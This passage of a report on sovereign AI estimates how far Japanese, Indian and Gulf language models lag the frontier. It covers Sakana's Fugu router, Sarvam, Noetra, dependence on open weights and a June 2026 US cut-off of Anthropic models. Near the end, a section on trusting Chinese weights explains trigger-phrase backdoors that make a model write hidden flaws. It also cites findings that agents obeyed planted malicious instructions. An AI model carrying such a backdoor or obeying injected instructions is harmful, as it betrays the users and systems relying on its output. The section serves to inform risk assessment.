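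Developers built the other Gulf models mainly to serve Arabic speakers. MBZUAI, Cerebras and G42's subsidiary Inception released the first Jais, with 13 billion parameters, in 2023. Training it on Cerebras chips avoided dependence on Nvidia, but the project still relied on a US supplier.

ALLaM began at Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority and now belongs to the state-owned company HUMAIN. Its developers made some versions by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2 and trained another from scratch. Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which built Fanar-1-9B on Google's Gemma 2. Version 3.0 is due in December 2026.

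ALLaM 7B and Fanar-1-9B are small models and, according to TII, weaker in Arabic than a Falcon model of similar size. They very probably trail the frontier by much more than K2 Horizon does, but average Arabic scores cannot show how many months behind they are.

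## Measuring Japan's and India's lag

India's Sarvam 105B trailed the frontier by about 17 to 20 months when Sarvam AI presented it in February 2026. That is roughly three times the lag of the strongest Korean and Gulf models in summer 2026. Japan's lag is harder to measure because its highest-scoring product, Sakana AI's Fugu, routes tasks to other labs' models, and the first models from its two most prominent projects to train models from scratch are due by spring 2027.

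The leading developers in both countries started with other firms' models and later began training their own. India's Sarvam made this change about a year before Japan's Sakana.

### Sakana's three lines of work

David Ha, a former Google researcher, co-founded Sakana in Tokyo in 2023 and decided against training a large model. He explained in The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech* that a new company copying the biggest laboratories had little chance of success, especially in Japan.

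At a symposium in October 2026, he said he now wants Sakana to combine the world's best models with its own, adapt models to Japanese values, and pre-train models from scratch (Sakana AI, 2026). The products for these, Fugu, Namazu and Sawara, correspond to three of the four degrees of dependence on foreign models.

### How Fugu works

A customer calls Fugu like any other model, but it relies on a pool of other models, called "workers". At the launch in June 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Sakana AI's Fugu Team, 2026) described two versions.

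The basic version picks one worker for each request. A language model reads the request, and a small extra layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each worker. Fugu can then forward the request without writing any text, so the choice adds little delay.

Sakana trained this choice in two stages. It first ran every worker several times on problems with known answers and recorded each worker's average success, *r*. It then trained Fugu to reproduce these shares:

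share of worker *j* = e^(*r*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(*r*ₖ/τ)

The constant τ sets how strongly the target shares favor the best worker. If three workers solve a problem in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts and τ is 0.3, their target shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Sakana trained Fugu on these shares rather than only on the best worker's name so that Fugu could also learn how close the others came.

The second stage used whole coding tasks, in which Fugu chooses a worker again at every turn. Sakana made many slightly altered copies of the chooser, ran each one on the tasks, and averaged the most successful copies to get the next version. Some models reason well but handle tools badly, and this stage lets Fugu learn which models do.

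Fugu Ultra, the slower version, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the worker that should carry it out, and a list of which earlier results that worker can see. Sakana found that without this restriction, later workers tended to follow the first one's approach. During training, a plan earned nothing if the software could not read it, half a point if the final answer was wrong, and a full point if it was right.

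### Fugu's results

Sakana AI described Fugu Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*. Neither of those Anthropic models was in the pool of worker models that Fugu Ultra uses. According to DataNorth's *Sakana AI launches Fugu and Fugu Ultra*, American export controls had cut off organisations in many countries from Anthropic's strongest models on 12 June. The fairest comparison is between Fugu Ultra and the models in its pool.

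| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best single worker | Ultra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder problems) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 |
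| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
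| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding passages in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 |

Fugu Ultra scores an average of 1.5 points above the best worker on each test, a demanding comparison because the best worker changes from test to test. A customer limited to one model would have done best with GPT-5.5, which Fugu Ultra beats by about four points on average. The basic Fugu beats GPT-5.5 by only about 1.5 points.

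The margins are less exact than the reported figures, because Sakana ran Fugu's tests itself but took the workers' scores from their developers wherever it could. On SWE-Bench Pro, the basic Fugu scored ten points lower than Opus 4.8, even though it could have sent every request to Opus. Either Fugu routed requests badly, or the Opus score came from a test that used better surrounding software than Sakana's plain harness.

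In another experiment, Fugu Ultra and the three workers each spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best worker. Sakana calls the gains consistent, but the difference is smaller than the variation between Fugu Ultra's three runs.

Independent evidence is limited and less favorable. DataNorth reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor who often tests new models, waited about 30 minutes for his usual coding tests and found that the output did not match Fable 5's.

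### Why Fugu's score isn't Japan's lag

American companies trained the models that produced Sakana's results, so the lag of roughly zero that those results imply for Japan in June 2026 shouldn't be taken at face value. Even the language models that select which model to use started from existing pre-trained weights. Those weights were presumably another developer's, since Sakana didn't announce its move into pre-training until that October.

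An update to Fugu Ultra shows how much its score depends on the models in its pool. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points from incorporating the latest frontier models, which is more than Fugu Ultra's largest margin over its workers in the original tests. Japan had not become better at training models in the meantime, and most of that gain would probably not have happened if the suppliers of those models had released nothing new.

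Sakana's own contribution is its lead over its suppliers' models, which it uses as workers. That lead was between 1.5 and four points in the launch results.

Sakana markets the pool as protection against being cut off, since Fugu can replace any worker. But the three main workers at launch all came from American companies, so replacing one with another would help in a dispute with a company but not with Washington. The pool has since broadened. For version 2.0, the product page, also called *Sakana Fugu*, describes a mix of open and specialised models and reports the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests. One of those five is Sakana's internal test. Without a full list of the workers and each one's share of the work, outsiders cannot tell how much of that result would survive an American embargo.

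### Namazu and Sawara

Sakana AI built Namazu by further training Kimi K2.6, one of Moonshot's open-weight models, on Japanese and on Japanese business practice. Sakana says Namazu keeps the original's performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If so, Namazu is no closer to the frontier in those areas than Kimi K2.6. Moonshot has since moved on to Kimi K3.

The measured gains are in the areas Sakana set out to change. On a test of whether political answers stay neutral between countries, the score rose from 34% to 56%. Namazu also beat Kimi K2.6 at following instructions in Japanese and at translating between Japanese and English. Preferred Networks, another Tokyo developer, designed the instruction test, but Sakana designed the other two. A Japanese ministry may well care more about neutral political answers than about matching the frontier, though a score of 56% still leaves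 much to correct.

Sawara will be the first of the three products that can show Sakana's own lag. According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026), Sakana plans to begin pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and, if all goes well, publish the weights in spring 2027. A larger version is to follow later that year. Sawara Small is for organisations that want to run a model on their own machines, so it will probably trail the frontier by a long way.

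凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026) reports an interview in which Ha explained the change of course. He called foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history and said that AI progress had now made training from scratch practical. The rapid depreciation supports his decision to wait, because the same level of ability costs less to reach each year. But the falling cost doesn't help Sakana catch up, since the frontier laboratories benefit from the same savings.

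Defence is another likely reason. In November 2026 Sakana set up a subsidiary to seek military contracts. The Defense Ministry plans to use Japanese-developed AI in its command systems, and a Sakana model is among the candidates, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026). A system that sends requests to American companies would be poorly suited to classified work.

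### Existing Japanese models

Japan already has models trained from scratch, including those from Preferred Networks and Sarashina2-70B from a SoftBank subsidiary. Much of the independent evidence about them comes from Japanese-language tests, which rank models but don't show how long ago the frontier was at the same level. The Swallow team's *Swallow LLM*, for example, compares Sarashina2-70B with adapted models and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had released stronger reasoning models by the time of that comparison, in 2025, so even a tie with GPT-4o would not have put a Japanese model at the frontier.

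The same researchers, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national research institute, also adapt foreign models. In February 2026 they released Qwen3 Swallow, a family of models built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of the three sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, had the best Japanese results among open models of their size or smaller, according to Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026). The researchers tested their own models, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. But if it is right, starting from Chinese weights was the best way to get a small open model with good Japanese, better even than using the models Japanese companies had trained for that purpose.

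The original Qwen3 32B's score gives a rough estimate of the lag. It scored 17 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). That was 36 points below Claude Opus 4.6, the frontier model in February 2026, a gap of 18 to 21 months at that winter's rate of progress. Extra training in reasoning may have raised the Swallow version's score somewhat. Japanese models of that size trained from scratch were probably no closer to the frontier, though a much larger one could have been.

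### Noetra, the state-backed consortium

The government has responded by backing Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry selected the group to receive up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years. It gets ¥387.3 billion in the first year, and the rest depends on its progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). The full amount is about 30 times what Sakana raised in its latest funding round.

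Development began in July, with engineers on loan from the member companies, AIST and Preferred Networks. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out three targets:

| Japanese fiscal year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2026 (to March 2027) | A reasoning model with strong Japanese, as the basis for AI agents |
| 2028 (to March 2029) | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
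| 2030 (to March 2031) | A model that understands physical space and can work in the real world |

Noetra aims to serve factories and robots rather than build the most capable general model. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, explains that Japan found it increasingly difficult to catch up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced fields, such as cyber defence. The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Stan's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026) reports that Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run Noetra, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan.

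The first model will be a poor test of what $6 billion can buy. Noetra plans a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, seven times as many as Mistral used for Large 4, but does not expect to open it until June 2028. Until then it will use computers that other Japanese companies operate. South Korea's frontier programme, with 10,000 chips of the same generation, is due to start 15 months before the centre opens.

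Measuring Noetra's lag may also be difficult. Noetra intends to share its models widely with Japanese companies, subject to the country's trade-control law, but has not promised to publish the weights. Unless it does, outside testers would need to be given access. The Intelligence Index also includes no robotics tasks, so a model could work very well in a car factory and still trail by a year or more on the index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot, which may be a more suitable measure.

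### Sarvam's move to training from scratch

Like Sakana with Namazu, Sarvam started by adapting another developer's model. Its 2025 model, Sarvam M, was a 23.6-billion-parameter adaptation of Mistral Small that scored 8 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch in India. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters, about ten billion of them active, and scored 18. Sarvam 30B, with only 2.4 billion active, scored 12. Both have an Apache 2.0 licence.

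Both new models beat Sarvam M, so Sarvam became more capable as well as more independent. But it would have started 15 points higher had it adapted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size as Sarvam 105B, came out in August 2025 and scored 33. At the frontier's pace that winter, a 15-point gain took seven and a half to nine months, which is a fair estimate of how much training from scratch added to Sarvam's measured lag.

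Sarvam 105B was 35 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 when the company presented it. At 1.7 to 2 points a month, that is a trend lag of 17.5 to 20.5 months.

The matching-date lag requires the first American model that would score 18 on version 4.0. Counting back at the same pace from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 49 in November 2025, gives a date between May and August 2024. Two releases close to that period are good candidates:

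| Possible first match | Release date | Lag on 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 20 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model | 12 September 2024 | 17 months |

An even earlier match is possible, because the frontier rose slowly before reasoning models appeared, so a small error in a score from that period shifts the date a lot. Using the date when anyone could download the weights would add at most six weeks to the lag, since Artificial Analysis reported its results on 2 April.

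Sarvam reached this level with relatively little computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. With ten billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 30 times as many. If Sarvam 105B matches the frontier of mid-2024, it is better than the original GPT-4 despite using far less computation. That supports Ha's view that training from scratch has become affordable, although the model was still more than a year behind the frontier.

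### Sarvam's own comparisons

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives a much more favourable picture. In the company's tables, Sarvam 105B outscores the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 on five of nine tests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of nine.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 0528 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
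| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 71.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| τ²-bench (tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 65.8 |

R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in the spring of 2025, so on these tests Sarvam 105B looks nine or ten months behind them. Its lag behind the frontier would be somewhat longer, because neither model was the strongest available at the time.

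Sarvam's comparisons are a best case, as the last two models in the table show. In Sarvam's full comparison, Sarvam 105B outscores GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size, on 13 of 14 tests, but GLM-4.5-Air leads by 23 to 18 on the Intelligence Index. Sarvam 105B also looks nearly level with gpt-oss-120B in the table, but trails it by 15 points on the index.

Most of Sarvam's tests consist of mathematics and exam questions, on which many models now do well. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to weaknesses that these tests miss. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. Sarvam's model also guesses far too often, and it scored −60 on a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

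Sarvam 105B does use tools well. Artificial Analysis combines some of its tests into an agentic index, on which Sarvam 105B scored 25 and GLM-4.5-Air 21. The lag may be shorter than 17 months for an Indian company that wants an assistant to look up orders and update records, but it is probably longer for one that wants a model to write code.

### The test in 22 Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim concerns Indian languages and relies on a test the company built itself. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English, with 50 for general conversation and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution and presented each translation both in the language's own script and in Latin letters, which many Indians use when typing on their phones. The full test has 4,840 prompts.

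For each prompt, Google's Gemini 3 compared Sarvam's answer with a rival model's. It judged them on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and length. For usefulness, it could use an English reference answer written by Claude Opus 4. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding.

Including Latin script is a good idea, because standard tests often don't reflect how people write. Sarvam also published the prompts, so others can repeat the test. But two of the four criteria, fluency and script, reward language quality more than reasoning. Prompts translated from English also reveal little about a model's knowledge of Indian law or customs, and Gemini may not be a reliable judge in languages with little written material online, such as Santali.

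The win rates appear to be a poor measure of general ability. In the technical subjects, the smaller Sarvam 30B won 87% of its comparisons, more than the 105B, although it is clearly weaker on the Intelligence Index. It may have faced weaker rivals. If so, a win rate cannot be turned into a lag without testing every model against the same opponents, including the current frontier model.

Sarvam probably has a cost advantage in Indian languages. The company says its tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, needs fewer tokens per word in these languages than those of other open models. Customers pay for each token and wait for it, so a model that needs half as many tokens for a sentence in Odia is cheaper and faster to use in that language, even if it is no more intelligent.

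### The IndiaAI Mission and BharatGen

Sarvam trained both models on computers that the IndiaAI Mission provided. The cabinet approved this programme in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years. The programme rents chips to Indian developers at subsidised prices, and by late 2025 it had more than 38,000 available.

Sarvam is one of 12 organisations that the mission chose to build Indian models. PIB, the government's press office, puts the support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore (about $27 million) in money and computing time in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). A team in the Korean contest gets chips worth slightly more than that every six months, and Noetra could receive over 200 times Sarvam's amount. A lag of a year and a half is not a bad result for that budget.

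BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium, presented its own model, Param2, at the same summit in February 2026. The model has 17 billion parameters and targets Indian languages in fields such as farming, healthcare and public administration. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) reported that BharatGen developed Param2 with the American company Nvidia and used Nvidia's software throughout training. BharatGen calls the model sovereign, but training a successor without Nvidia's tools would take extra work. Param2 is a sixth of Sarvam 105B's size, so it is unlikely to be closer to the frontier.

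Sarvam has announced plans to train much larger models. It is also working with the state of Odisha on a 50-megawatt AI centre and with Tamil Nadu on a 20-megawatt one, which would add computing power. If Sarvam 105B was still India's best model in early December 2026, the country's lag had grown to well over two years by then.

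## Judging whether open-weight models let these countries keep pace

A country may want to use strong AI, adapt it to its own language and institutions, or be able to build it. To use it, a country needs little more than open weights and machines to run them on. Open weights are also enough for most adaptation, because a team can continue training the model, though deeper changes are harder without the original data and earlier checkpoints. Open weights help little with building, because a downloaded model doesn't come with the data, the chips or the people needed to train another.

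The lags of Mistral, Motif, Sarvam and the others measure how far their countries trail in building models. A country can trail much less in using them, and anyone willing to send their work to an American company normally has no lag at all. Open-weight models matter for work that people will not send abroad, and for times when the American company is not allowed to serve them.

### The case that downloading is enough

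Anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model on the day the developer publishes the weights. So the best model a country with those machines can use is never further behind the frontier than the best open model, whoever made it.

India in February 2026 is the clearest example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about that level in December, so an Indian company that downloaded GLM-5 was roughly two months behind the frontier. A company that chose India's own Sarvam 105B instead, presented a week after GLM-5, was at least 17 months behind.

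The same comparison comes out the same way for France and South Korea:

| Date (index version) | Home-trained model | Score | Best open-weight model | Score | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (4.0) | Sarvam 105B, India | 18 | GLM-5 | 50 | 53 |
| April 2026 (4.0) | Mistral Medium 3.5, France | 39 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 60 |
| August 2026 (4.1.1) | Motif 3, South Korea | 47 | Kimi K3 | 60 | 63 |
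| October 2026 (5) | Mistral Large 4, France | 26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 32 | 58 |

In every row, a buyer who cared only about capability was better off downloading the best open model than waiting for a domestic one. All of these open models were Chinese.

### How far the best open models trail

By the last row, though, downloadable models were no longer close to the frontier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the best models with published weights scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, 33 points ahead of the best open-weight models. The frontier has recently risen by about four points a month, so that gap is a lag of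 about eight months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could shorten that lag. It scored 46 on version 5, but its weights were not yet public at the time. 杨 reports that Moonshot promised to release them by 4 November. If it did, the gap to Fable 5.2 is 19 points, or about five months.

Much of the widening came from a change in the tests. Artificial Analysis already counts K3.1 Pro as an open model, and on that basis the gap between the best open and closed models grew from three points to 12 when it switched to version 5 of its tests. GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an older version, a few points behind the leading closed models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

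The older versions probably understated how far open models lag. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GLM-5 scored 146.6 points, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. That puts the central estimate of its lag at about ten months instead of two. The uncertainty is large, and at the top of GLM-5's 90% interval the lag would be under three months.

Kimi K3 shows the same split. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) put it about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index and more than four months behind on the ECI. The post argues that the Intelligence Index of the time measured everyday usefulness more than general capability, because agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of it. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The lag would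 be noticeable in a mathematics department but may hardly matter to a firm that uses Kimi K3 to automate invoices.

The lag of five to eight months on version 5 is also close to the six months that Epoch AI found for early 2026 under its strict rule for a match. A fair estimate is therefore that a country relying only on open weights uses models about half a year behind the frontier. By October, choosing a French model over a Chinese one would have put that country only slightly further behind. Mistral Large 4 scored six points below the best published Chinese weights, which is about six weeks of frontier progress, though the gap would grow to five months if K3.1 Pro's weights were published.

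### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The space they take up depends on how precisely each number is stored. Moonshot released its recent K2 models in a four-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, and at that precision K3 needs

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

GLM-5, with about a quarter as many parameters, is slightly larger at 1.5 terabytes, because Z.ai published it with 16 bits per parameter.

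All 1,400 gigabytes must fit in the memory of the AI chips, because reading the weights from disk for every token would be far too slow. Dividing 1,400 gigabytes by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips. Real installations need more, because the chips also store intermediate results for each user's text, and because most servers hold eight chips, so the number is usually rounded up to a multiple of eight.

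| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Minimum for the weights | Practical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 18 | 24 |
| H200 | 141 | 10 | 16 |
| B200 | 192 | 8 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 | 5 | 8 |

The model would just fit on eight B200s, leaving less than a tenth of their memory free, and a few users with long documents could fill that.

The Korean government pays about $60,000 a year to rent a B200, so 16 of them cost just under $1 million a year. That is a lot for a small company, but South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier programme would pay for more than 3,000 16-chip installations for a year. Each installation can serve only a limited number of people at once, however. The 1,000 or so chips that each Korean contest team receives would run about 60 copies of Kimi K3, which may be too few for a country of more than 50 million people.

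Adapting the whole model takes far more memory than running it. Standard training software stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it keeps a precise copy of the weight, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, which would fill more than 230 B200s, plus the memory used to process the training text. Most teams would leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which needs little more memory than running the model but usually changes it less.

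Hardware is a weaker objection for users who can accept a smaller model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B takes 54 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H100. It trailed Kimi K3 by eight points on version 4.1.1, or about three months of progress at that summer's pace.

The chips are still American designs. Einstein (2026) shows in *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* that a country's choice of model does little to change this. A country that downloads a Chinese model and one that trains its own will usually both buy from Nvidia.

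### Licences and the next release

Licence terms matter more to companies than to governments. Epoch AI marks Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Google's Gemma 4 as open weights with restricted use, while Moonshot's later K2.5 and K2.6 are unrestricted. A ministry that broke a restrictive licence in an emergency might face a lawsuit, but the model would keep running. A startup that sells a service built on the model could lose its business over a breach.

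The greater danger is that developers never release the next model's weights. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its stronger models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta later published weights under the name Muse Spark Open, but that model scores seven points below the best Chinese models on version 5.

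Copied weights stay useful but fall further behind the frontier over time. If every developer stopped publishing weights in November 2026, a country using the best open model would be five to eight months behind at first and 17 to 20 months behind a year later, which is how far behind India's Sarvam 105B was at its release. Open weights therefore give a country about a year to prepare before the models it uses are as far behind as those India's own developers build.

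### Whether adapting teaches a country to build

Counterpoint found that 56% of sovereign models, meaning models built to be under a country's own control, are adapted from existing open models, according to Middle East AI News. South Korea accounts for 17% of the models trained from scratch and Japan for 11%. These percentages are based on the number of models, so a seven-billion-parameter model counts as much as one a hundred times larger.

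Another count gives almost the same share. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers under the name consensusdrift, reports that 40 model projects had disclosed their method by January 2026. Of these, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from open weights and four did both, so 23 of the 40 (58%) relied at least partly on someone else's weights.

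Those weights were mostly American. Meta's Llama appeared in 14 of 36 cases, Mistral's models in seven, Google's Gemma in six and Alibaba's Qwen in five. Although the best open models were Chinese, national projects did not yet depend on China, partly because many projects began when Llama was stronger. But Qwen was gaining. One new national project adopted it in each quarter of 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the UAE and Uganda.

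It is harder to say whether a team that adapts models learns to train its own, and nobody seems to have studied this directly. Adapting models teaches some of the necessary skills, such as cleaning text, writing tests, running reinforcement learning and keeping a cluster busy, and post-training now produces a growing share of the improvement in frontier models. Adapting does not teach a team how to choose an architecture, mix trillions of tokens of data, or rescue a two-month run on thousands of chips when training becomes unstable. Mistakes in that work cost millions, and a team that starts from finished weights doesn't get to learn from them.

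Sarvam's move from adapting open-weight models to training from scratch is consistent with the idea that developers learn useful skills by adapting, but its subsidised chips may have mattered more. The UAE's K2 line doesn't help test this idea, because the university had trained its own model before it adapted Qwen. South Korea's officials evidently doubt that developers learn enough when they use borrowed components, since they excluded Naver for using them. The most defensible view is that developers gain about half of the skill by adapting models, and that a government that wants them to gain the rest has to pay for training runs, including some that fail.

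### The June 2026 cut-off

Countries that rely on closed models risk losing access to them, as happened on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order the company received that day. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

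Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

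In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals and companies had lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada and other middle powers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for greater European digital autonomy.

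The European Commission was more conciliatory. Its digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, its negotiator asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it. Nine days before the cut-off, the Commission had presented a plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity, but only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet its strong standard of European control.

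Many companies did not want to go even that far. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes firms warning that having to buy local would lead to isolation and inefficiency. Mistral's regulated customers, by contrast, put continuity first. Both reactions make sense, since a bank has more to lose from an interruption than a marketing agency does.

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the fears were overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security problem, and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He is probably right about the motive. The immediate damage was also small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for any hospital to depend on it, and the best remaining closed model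 was only four points weaker. But users lose the service whatever the motive, and Reiners himself notes that American controls on frontier models have tightened since.

Open weights limit how far losing access to American closed models would set back a foreign company. If Washington had cut off all of those models in mid-November, a foreign company with the hardware to run open-weight models would have been set back five to eight months. Without open weights, a company in India would have been set back more than two years, to the level of Sarvam 105B.

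Open-weight models may become unavailable just when a country loses access to closed ones. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, much the same concern that led Washington to suspend Fable 5. As models get better at breaking into computers, governments may restrict closed models while developers withhold the weights of new open ones.

### Whether governments can trust Chinese weights

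Security agencies have objected most clearly to Chinese online services. Australia banned DeepSeek's products and web services from government devices in February 2025, and the Czech government banned them from its public administration that July. Both worried that the Chinese state could obtain user data. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on machines without an internet connection avoids this problem.

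The weights can also carry risks. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then to write code with a hidden flaw. Nobody can find such an instruction by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they include the phrase. A developer is more likely to leave a model insecure through carelessness than to sabotage it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The centre has an interest in American success, and the DeepSeek model is now old, but any buyer can run a similar test on a current model.

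Public bodies already accept Chinese weights for some work. Japan's AIST helped build Qwen3 Swallow, and the Thai and Emirati projects used Qwen although both countries are close American partners. But few armed forces would use a rival's model in their command systems, however well it did in tests. Reiners thinks the appeal of cheap Chinese models may prove irresistible in Europe, even as the EU grows warier of Chinese technology. That seems likely for translation, summaries and routine coding, where people check the output, but much less likely where an undetected error could disable a power grid.

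### A test for choosing between adopting, adapting and building

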